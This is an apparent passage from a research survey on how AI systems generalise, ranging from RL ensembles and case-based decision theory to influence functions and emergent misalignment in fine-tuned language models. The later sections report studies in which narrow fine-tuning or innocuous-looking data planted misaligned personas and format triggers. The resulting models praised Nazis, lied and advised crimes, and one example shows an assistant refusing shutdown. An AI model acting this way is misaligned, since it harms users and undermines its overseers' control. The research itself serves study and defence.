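The gains from ensembles did not carry over to a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and combined them by majority vote or by averaging. Neither method did significantly better than a single agent, apart from a slight improvement with 10 levels. They suspect this is because the fatal action in the grid comes one step before the lava, whereas in CoinRun it is a jump several steps earlier, and the character cannot avoid the lava once it is in the air. A blocker that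 recognises only the last action before the lava would therefore act too late in CoinRun.

They then tested whether the ensemble could at least predict a fall, so that the agent could ask a human to intervene. Each of the five agents estimated its future reward, and the warning score was

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. With 10 training levels, including the disagreement σ improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on 25 levels. The signal was therefore most useful when little time remained to act on it.

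### Language-model agents since 2025

These earlier experiments used networks trained from scratch on simple games. A language model starts reinforcement learning with broad knowledge from pretraining, so it might need fewer environments.

Recent evidence suggests that variety in training environments still matters. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku puzzles, and checks the answers. They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Performance on the unseen environments consistently rose with the number of training environments. A shortage of problems cannot explain the weaker results with a single environment, since one program can generate an unlimited supply. The models give one answer to each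 problem rather than acting over many steps, so the result may not extend fully to agents.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act over many steps. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, including an online shop, a search task and a simulated household, then tested them in the other four. Training on the household tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on them from 27 to 92 out of 100. Across all the environments, the average gain in unseen environments was only about 3.4 points.

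The model generalised much better to harder tasks when the rules were familiar. Training it only on the shop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones by 60 points. Transfer between environments depended on which two were involved. Training on search raised the shop score by 18 points, probably because both tasks require good queries. Training on BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step, lowered the shop score from 29 to 10. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's learned reliance on the list, which makes the list a shortcut like the red carpet.

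One of their failures closely resembles the repeated guesses in Ghosh and colleagues' image task. An agent trained on household tasks kept sending nearly the same search query, got the same results and never recovered. An agent trained on search also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific and eventually succeeded.

Adding a second training environment did not always help on unseen tasks. A model trained on a crafting game scored 38 in the shop, but further training on BabyAI reduced this to 23. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' finding, since two environments are very few and BabyAI's list of actions is an unusually strong shortcut. But it means that the number of environments is a poor guide to generalisation unless we also know how they differ.

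*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) separates three practices that researchers often group as "environment scaling". For the delivery robot, these would be recording more trips on the same routes, adding new delivery jobs in the same building, and moving to buildings where the lifts and doors work differently. Only the last changes the environment's rules. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its commands. Earlier work often kept the harness fixed, even when it varied the tasks and environments.

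Building hundreds of environments by hand is slow, so some researchers generate them. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 synthetic environments made of code and databases, and reports strong results on three benchmarks after training in these environments alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a language model to simulate 4,000 training environments based on a small set of real interactions. Its method varies the details of each environment but keeps the underlying workflow, so an agent could still rely on a feature of the workflow that all the variants share. These environments therefore provide less evidence than 4,000 independent ones would.

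## Similarity: which past cases count as like the present one

A past episode helps with a new situation only if the two are alike in some way that matters. A *similarity function* is a rule that sets how much each past case counts towards the present one. Some systems contain an explicit rule, such as one that retrieves the five past episodes most like the current one. An ordinary neural network has no such rule, so researchers have to infer which cases it treats as alike from how training on one case changes its output on another.

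### Case-based decision theory

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) built a theory of choice on similarity. In *case-based decision theory*, a decision maker remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, an action and an outcome. The value of an action a in a new problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r).

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which the decision maker took action a. In each case, q is the past problem, r is the outcome, u(r) is how good that outcome was, and s(p, q) is the similarity between q and the present problem p, which is never negative. The decision maker chooses the action with the highest sum. *Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1992), which presents an earlier version of the theory, contrasts it with expected utility theory, which starts from a list of possible states of the world. Case-based decision theory needs neither that list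 nor probabilities.

Suppose the delivery robot has two past cases on record. It pushed through a cardboard box that blocked its way, with an outcome of +1, and through a glass vase, with an outcome of −10. Now it comes to a square ceramic pot.

| Similarity judged by | Weight of the box | Weight of the vase | Value of "push through" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = +0.4 |
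| Material | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7.9 |

The robot has no stored case of going round an obstacle, so the sum for that action is empty and its value is 0. With the same memories, recorded outcomes and decision rule, the robot pushes through the pot if the weights follow shape and goes round it if they follow material.

Because the theory adds up cases, many small successes can outweigh a disaster. With the material weights, each further cardboard box adds 0.1 to the value of pushing through. After 81 boxes, the boxes contribute +8.1 and the vase −8, so the robot pushes through the pot. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002), in *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, state the assumption behind this as an axiom and describe a voter who violates it by never supporting a candidate convicted of embezzlement, however often that candidate has performed well. They call this preference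 quite reasonable, but their theory rules it out, which makes the theory a poor fit for catastrophes.

More experience does not always correct a bad similarity function. *Case-Based Optimization* explains that once some actions reach a decision maker's aspiration level, the decision maker chooses only among those. A robot that is satisfied with +1 for pushing through boxes may therefore never discover that going round them is worth +2. *Perception of probabilities in situations of risk* (2010) shows that people who judge probabilities from similar past cases learn the true probabilities if their similarity function becomes stricter as their memory grows. If the function stays the same, their biases persist however much data they collect. A robot whose similarity function became stricter would stop using its experience with cardboard to judge ceramics once it had met enough ceramics.

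### Similar in what respect?

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar is uninformative until someone specifies how they are alike. At an airport, a bystander might group suitcases by colour and shape, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner.

Goodman also argued that any two things share as many properties as any other two, if belonging to the same set, however arbitrary, counts as a shared property. In a world with only a box, a vase and a pot, the pot and the box belong together to two sets, one containing just the two of them and one containing all three objects. The pot and the vase also share two sets, so the pot is exactly as similar to the box as to the vase unless some properties count for more than others. The no-free-lunch theorem has a similar structure, since giving every possible problem equal weight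 leaves no reason to prefer one prediction to another.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory gives a partial answer. In their paper with Wakker, they derive the similarity function, together with the utilities, from a person's choices given various real and hypothetical memories, rather than assuming it. Suppose someone would stop pushing through pots after hearing about one more broken vase, but not after hearing about one more crushed box. This difference is evidence of how much each case counts for them. The method can measure a person's similarity function, but not how well that function predicts what happens to pots.

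Which similarities matter can also depend on the action. Gilboa and Schmeidler give the example that driving on the left in New York is much like driving on the right in London, since both are on the wrong side of the road. They therefore extend the theory to compare problem-action pairs.

### Nearest neighbours and kernels

*Nearest-neighbour* methods, long used in machine learning, apply similarity directly. They represent each case as a vector of numbers, find the recorded case closest to the new one and copy its answer, or take a vote among several close cases. Training is little more than storing the record.

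A *kernel* is a similarity function K(x, x′) that equals a dot product of the two cases' features, which is the sum of the products of matching features. Suppose two features, squareness and brittleness, describe each object. The box is (1, 0), the vase (0, 1) and the pot (1, 1), so the pot has a similarity of 1 to each of the others. If the engineers triple the brittleness values, the vase becomes (0, 3) and the pot (1, 3). The pot's similarity to the vase rises to 9, while its similarity to the box remains 1. Choosing and scaling the features is one way to specify what Goodman called the respects in which things are similar.

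A *kernel machine* predicts with a weighted sum over its training examples,

y(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b,

where x_i is the i-th example, and training sets the weights a_i and the constant b. As *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) notes, the kernel alone is enough for these calculations, so nobody has to write out the features. This makes it possible to use very long or even infinite lists of features.

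### Can a neural network be a kernel machine?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that a neural network's output can take almost the same form as a kernel machine's, although the network keeps weights rather than examples. The result applies to networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss through small weight adjustments. For any input, the *gradient* of the output lists how much the output would change if each weight rose slightly.

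Suppose a network has only two weights. The gradient of its score for "push through" is (1, 0) for the pot and (0.8, 0.6) for the vase. Their dot product is 0.8. A small step that lowers the vase's score by 0.01 to correct a mistake will then lower the pot's score by 0.008, even though no pot was in the training data. Adding up such effects over every example and every step gives the network's final output:

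y(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b.

Here K is the *path kernel*, which accumulates the dot products of the gradients at x and x_i over the course of training. The weight a_i reflects how strongly the loss on example i pushed the output, and b is the network's output before training. Two inputs can look very different and still be close under this kernel. For example, Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave can be any distance apart, but a model's gradients are similar at all of them.

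The equation is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps, and it requires a differentiable model and loss. Domingos extends it to training on random subsets of the data, but not to other variants of gradient descent. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) covers step sizes that change during training, and *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a correction for the curvature that the original equation leaves out.

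Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and match new inputs against it. There are good reasons not to take this literally. An ordinary kernel machine gives each training example one weight a_i that applies to every new input. Domingos acknowledges that both a_i and b in his equation depend on the new input x, so no fixed table of example weights would reproduce the network.

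Training also moves in steps of finite size, and Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that steps of the size used in practice depart from the smooth path enough to cause significant errors. They derived an exact version for such steps, which is generally a sum of kernel machines, one for each step. For classifiers trained with the usual loss, the sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the untrained network gives the same output for every input. In one of their examples, predictions were highly confident in regions far from any training point. Similarity in a network therefore need not fade with distance the way it does with many hand-chosen kernels.

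Domingos's most disputed conclusion is that networks do not really discover new representations, because their features are the gradients of a function engineers chose in advance. But training changes the weights, and therefore the gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a model with a fixed kernel cannot describe improvements that come from a network's internal features specialising or starting to ignore irrelevant details. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) showed that extremely wide networks that learn features are also kernel machines, but with kernels that depend on the data. These kernels had lower test loss on benchmark datasets than the corresponding fixed ones. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) cites many proofs that learned features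 have computational advantages for particular kinds of problem.

Domingos's theorem is best read as a description of a network after training. The path kernel depends on the path that training took, so nobody can use it to predict before training whether the robot will treat a pot like a box or like a vase. For language models, researchers can test which cases the model treats as similar by training it on one narrow kind of example and observing what else changes.

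### Tracing decisions to past cases

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, tried to recover a case-based decision rule from trained networks. They froze each network and used its last hidden layer as the representation. They then fitted a linear model that predicted the outcome of each action from this representation. Such a model's prediction always equals a weighted sum of past outcomes,

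Q(x, a) = Σ α_i(x) r_i(a),

where r_i(a) is the outcome of action a in training case i. The weight α_i(x) depends only on the representations and is the same for every action. Apart from the signs of the weights, this is the form of Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula.

In a simulated task where Yan and colleagues knew the true case-based values, the fitted scores correlated with those values at 0.996 when computed from the trained network's representation, but at only 0.39 when computed from the raw inputs. The fitted model chose the same action as the network on 99% of test inputs in an electricity-bidding task, 98% in a task based on income data and 95% in one based on credit-card defaults.

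However, the weights did not behave like similarities. Case-based decision theory allows no negative weights, but Yan and colleagues found some in all 250 bidding inputs they checked, and on average 44% of the weights were negative. A negative weight makes a bad outcome count in favour of an action and a good outcome count against it. If the vase had a weight of −0.1, its outcome of −10 would add 1 point in favour of pushing through the pot.

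Yan and colleagues also compared a network with an explicit case-based rule that used the 50 most similar past cases. The two chose the same bid for 95.9% of inputs, but their scores for the most aggressive bid had a correlation of only 0.112. Agreement on actions is therefore weak evidence that two systems rely on the same cases. In another test, removing the ten cases that most supported a decision and refitting the model had no clear effect on the decision's margin. These results may not carry over to large models, because the networks were small and the researchers constructed the outcomes.

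### Agents that look up past episodes

Some agents store their episodes and search them when they need to act. An early example is neural episodic control, which Alexander Pritzel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It stores representations of past situations with estimates of the reward that followed each action. To estimate the value of an action in a new situation, it uses the estimates from the nearest stored situations. *Memento* (2025), a paper on improving language-model agents without retraining the model, cites this work alongside psychological research on case-based reasoning.

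Language-model agents typically store a summary of each episode with its *embedding*, a vector that represents the meaning of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such an agent retrieves the episodes most similar to a new task and adds them to the model's context. The agent in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) retrieves five past examples with written critiques of them. *REMem* (2026) instead links events and facts in a graph that the agent can search in several steps. It reports outperforming earlier memory systems by 3.4 percentage points on recalling past events and by 13.4 points on reasoning about them.

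When a system looks up past episodes in a separate step, researchers can change the similarity function and keep everything else the same. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making*, did this with an agent that predicts whether a price will rise or fall. The agent compared either text embeddings of market reports or vectors of technical indicators, prices and trading volumes. On futures contracts for the S&P 500, a US share index, its accuracy was 56% with text and 64% with numbers.

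This may be because the text embeddings made almost every past episode look equally relevant, with average similarities of 0.90 to 0.91 and hardly any variation. The numerical vectors gave averages of 0.64 to 0.70 and a variance roughly ten times as large. Xu and colleagues explain that the reports were alike in meaning whatever the market was doing.

The gain in accuracy is less certain. Random guesses between "rise" and "fall" should be right about half the time, but in this test they scored 41%, which suggests that chance alone can move the results by several points. On crude oil, the agent with memory scored 56.0%, slightly below the 57.7% of an earlier system without memory.

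Even with a good similarity function, the agent has to decide how to use the episodes it finds. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists how much a recalled episode should influence the agent's reasoning as an open problem, along with where an episode should begin and end.

### How much a borrowed action can cost

Copying the right action from a similar case is safe only if small differences between situations have small effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, state this as a condition called *local generalisation*. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at a given step by taking action a in situation s, and let π(s) be the action of a mentor, a person or system that can demonstrate what to do. The condition is that, for some fixed number L and all situations s and s′,

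|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees for agents that ask for help depend on the condition that using the mentor's action from another situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.01 and the situations are 3 units apart, the chance changes by at most 3 percentage points.

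Their example is a spot on an X-ray that may be a tumour. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks, but suppose the risk jumps just above 3 mm. Leaving the spot alone then avoids disaster with probability 0.999 up to 3 mm and 0.95 above it, while operating avoids disaster with probability 0.998 at any size. The mentor leaves a 3 mm spot alone. Doing the same for a 3.1 mm spot reduces the chance of avoiding disaster by 0.048 compared with operating. The sizes differ by 0.1 mm, so L must be at least 0.48. For a 3.001 mm spot, L must be at least 48. The required value grows without limit as the size approaches 3 mm from above, so no fixed L satisfies the condition.

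Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would represent these two spots as dissimilar. For instance, the engineers could add a second coordinate that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. Spots on opposite sides of the threshold would then be at least 1 unit apart, and L = 0.048 would be enough. But the engineers would already have to know about the jump to add this coordinate.

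The agent only needs to find out how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant one in which it asked the mentor. It does not need to know L or the full encoding. Plaut and colleagues consider finding this distance easier than constructing the encoding, but still hard. The distance must also be based on the features that matter. A robot that measures only shape would find the ceramic pot close to a cardboard box and would not ask.

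### Distances in many dimensions

Measuring situations in every respect, to avoid missing an important one, makes the distances between them less informative. Suppose each situation is a point with k independent coordinates, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. When k = 2, the nearest of 10,000 recorded cases is typically about a hundred times closer to a new case than the average one is. When k = 1,000, it is only about 7% closer. The average distance grows roughly with √k, from about 0.5 to about 13, while the typical variation around it stays at about 0.2, so the recorded cases are all almost equally far from the new one.

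A record of fixed size covers less of the space as the number of coordinates grows. Dividing each of k coordinates into ten intervals produces 10^k cells. A record of 10,000 trips could in principle put one case in each cell with four coordinates, but could reach at most one cell in a million with ten.

Real representations are usually less scattered than this because their coordinates depend on one another. The pixels of a camera image, for example, mostly vary together as the robot moves. Domingos argues that path kernels also help because they compare gradients rather than raw inputs. Yet he observes that deep networks can quickly get worse as an input moves away from the nearest training example, as one would expect of kernel methods in many dimensions.

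A network can make distances between cases more informative by learning to ignore irrelevant details, but it has to learn which details are irrelevant from its record. If the robot never met a fragile obstacle in 10,000 trips, an obstacle's material made no difference to any outcome. The network could then ignore material without losing accuracy on the record, and might represent the ceramic pot as very similar to the cardboard box.

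## What language models treat as similar: evidence from training experiments

The delivery robot's engineers could find out whether its network treats a ceramic pot like a glass vase by correcting its behaviour with vases and checking whether its behaviour with pots changes too. Researchers run the same kind of test on large language models. They also trace an output back to the training examples that contributed most to it.

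### Tracing outputs to training examples

The most direct way to measure what one example contributed would be to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive for a large model. An *influence function* estimates the result from the trained model alone. For a training example z and a measured quantity f, such as the loss on a particular answer, the influence is

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

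where θ stands for the model's weights, L(z, θ) is the loss on z, and ∇ marks a gradient with respect to the weights. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the weights. Without H, the formula would be a dot product of gradients, like the path kernel's measure of similarity.

In the earlier two-weight network, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are now the gradients of the loss for the pot and the vase. If the training data resist changes to both weights with a strength of 1, the vase's influence on the pot's loss is −0.8. If they resist changes to the first weight twice as strongly, the influence is −0.4. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of the vase. With 10,000 examples and an influence of −0.4, the pot's loss would fall by 0.00004.

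Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test used a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the conversation but had little to do with its subject; one was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

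Larger models showed the same move towards abstract similarity in programming, mathematics and text in different languages. But a training text still had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Its influence fell almost to zero when the order was reversed.

Influence functions poorly predict what retraining would do, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. They better approximate a small adjustment that fits the added example while keeping the model's weights and outputs close to their current values. They would therefore miss any larger reorganisation that an example helped cause during training. Grosse and colleagues also searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

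Li, Zhao and colleagues later found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). They blame errors in approximating H and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data.

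Newer methods are designed to avoid some of these problems. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes two copies of a model, trains one towards a given output and the other away from it, and ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) scores individual tokens and combines the highest scores in each document. The paper also identifies redundancy as one cause of error. For example, if a thousand web pages state the same fact, removing any one of them barely changes the model's answer, even though the model learned the fact from those pages.

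A text can also score highly without having the property that matters for the model's behaviour. It may instead share some other feature with the output that tends to occur alongside that property. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not explicitly check for this. Results can also depend on the choice of method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Attribution is therefore most useful for suggesting learned similarities that researchers can then test by changing the training data.

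### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they continued training the finished model on a small dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning. After this training, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly across unrelated subjects.

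Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment. The researchers suggested that the legitimate purpose explains the insecure code without implying malice by the assistant. If so, the models trained on the original data generalised from what the code implied about the assistant, since the second control dataset contained the same code.

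Later work found some misalignment in the teaching control too. Dubiński and colleagues added wording that resembled the teaching requests to the usual test questions. After training on the teaching data, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to these questions 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so without the added wording. The rate for GPT-4o with the added wording was only 0.3%. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without it.

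These rates come from answers to eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When trained on the car advice, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

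*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four smaller models whose weights are public. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training on subtly harmful answers in three fields. After training on good answers in the same fields, no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time.

| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
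|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 | 21 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 17 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 25 | 27 |

### A persona from ninety answers

Training data can also change a model's behaviour when no single example is harmful. In a later study, Betley and colleagues called such effects *weird generalisation*. In one of their datasets, 90 answers to personal questions matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer was innocuous, but together they pointed to him. All 90 questions asked for replies in an unusual format, and the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples that did not use that format.

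The trained GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the training and asked the resulting models for their name in the unusual format. The models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. When the eight standard questions used this format, 11% of the models' answers were misaligned. The models had combined scattered facts into an identity and extended it to questions the 90 answers did not cover.

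Dubiński and colleagues also built a dataset of recipes that gives an unusually direct measure of learned similarity. Fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient made up 20% of the recipes, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Asking how to make quick money in the maritime industry raised the rate from zero to 4.3%. Of the two trips, the model treated the fishing trip as more similar to the fish recipes, although neither question was about cooking.

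### Features inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of that activity. The researchers compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then tested these by *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the internal activity while the model writes.

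The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Other features that affected misalignment were active on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, a level at which the standard questions revealed no misalignment.

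Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. The strongest feature in Qwen 2.5 produced them only 16% of the time. Features picked at random almost never had such an effect, and only a fifth of those selected for their apparent meaning did. How much fine-tuning had raised a feature's activity did not predict how well steering with it would work.

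Vetter and colleagues then used attribution to investigate where these features came from, searching a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many of the top matches were about villains, domination or people harming others. The search shows what the features respond to, but not that these documents created them. The models' pretraining data are secret, so the researchers used a public collection instead.

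When a language model tidied the documents into answers without changing their content, training on those answers never produced a rate of misaligned answers above 5%, and many answers became incoherent. When a language model instead wrote a new request and answer inspired by each document, training on these produced a rate of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with little incoherence. The same procedure with random documents produced 4.0%. The content of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the form or style of the machine-written answers, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of form and style.

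### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including malicious ones. On their account, fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious persona because doing so makes such code more likely, and the persona's other behaviour becomes more likely too. In a reinforcement learning experiment that supports this account, they rewarded a model for incorrect answers and it became broadly misaligned, even though its only feedback was a single number for each answer. This suggests that training had activated something already in the model. However, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that a closely related theory, the persona selection model, does not predict how coherent the new persona will be or whether that persona fully explains the model's behaviour.

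*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. To test this, it proposes training a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the original model's questionnaire answers for each persona. If the assistant still became harmful while the personas stayed distinct, this damage would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

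A different explanation is that training favours simple solutions. "Be harmful" may be simpler than "be harmful only when writing code", and both fit a dataset that contains only insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for narrower solutions that fit the training data equally well but left the model better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples, as the simplicity explanation predicts, but their search may have missed one.

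The connection between insecure code and other harmful behaviour may also have formed in pretraining. In the same study, the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. That would be surprising if fine-tuning alone had created the connection.

These explanations are compatible. For example, "be harmful" could be a simple solution because the model has already learned a villain character from fiction. Steering experiments cannot distinguish between the explanations, because all of them allow for a feature that controls the behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

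The most informative experiment would change the pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models, one without texts about villains and harmful agency, and then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If only the model pretrained on those texts became broadly misaligned, this would be strong evidence that the connection comes from pretraining. If both did, the malicious character in the persona explanation would have to come from another source. Vetter and colleagues say that adding or filtering such documents would directly test their attribution results, but that this was beyond their computing budget.

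### Weak effects and failed replications

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Part of Ministral's score may be due to a loss of ability, since its results on ordinary capability tests fell by almost 7 percentage points. Qwen's near-zero score may be due to the training method, which added a small set of trainable weights but left parts of this model's unusual architecture untouched.

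Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, the dataset that started this research. The models' average rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions was zero, but the training increased discrimination by 0.18 on the researchers' scale. A single rate can hide differences in other behaviour. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour.

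The rate also depends on how researchers score the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judges and threshold rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a Llama model on harmless but odd data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological material. A rate of a few per cent after training on harmful data may therefore partly reflect how unusual the data are.

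Reports that misaligned models recover easily need similar care. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice. Training on 40 examples of good advice then seemed to restore its alignment, and further bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Earlier work had reported a sudden turn in the direction of weight changes as an internal sign of misalignment. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, this turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in later ones.

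### Mitigations that leave triggers behind

Mixing harmful data with ordinary conversations often makes emergent misalignment seem to disappear, but changing the answer format can reveal it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used equal amounts of each kind of data, and only one of its six models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions even when 90% of the data were insecure code. When they asked for the answers as Python strings, the rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code.

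This is consistent with the simplicity explanation, because a rule of being harmful everywhere no longer fits the training data once they include good conversations. But the narrower rule that the model learned instead still applied well beyond code, to any question that looked like a coding task.

A smaller effect remained after further training on good data. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, the same kind of prompt still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that kind of prompt.

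Another remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes as eliciting a trait during training to suppress it later. For example, researchers add the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example, so that the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour. The model then behaves better without the instruction. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, however, models trained this way also gave misaligned answers after harmless instructions, such as an instruction to be a truth-seeking AI.

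They also inoculated models against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but did so nearly 100% of the time when given this one. Telling them *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. The models apparently responded more to the resemblance between the two instructions than to their opposite meanings. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better.

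### From fine-tuning to ordinary training

GPT-4.1 had already learned who Hitler was in pretraining, since the ninety fine-tuning answers about music and family could not have taught it that. Its answers changed when it used that knowledge. A few examples can thus have broad effects when they select a pattern the model has already learned. The number of fine-tuning examples is then a poor guide to how far the change will spread, because the pretraining data determines much of the new behaviour.

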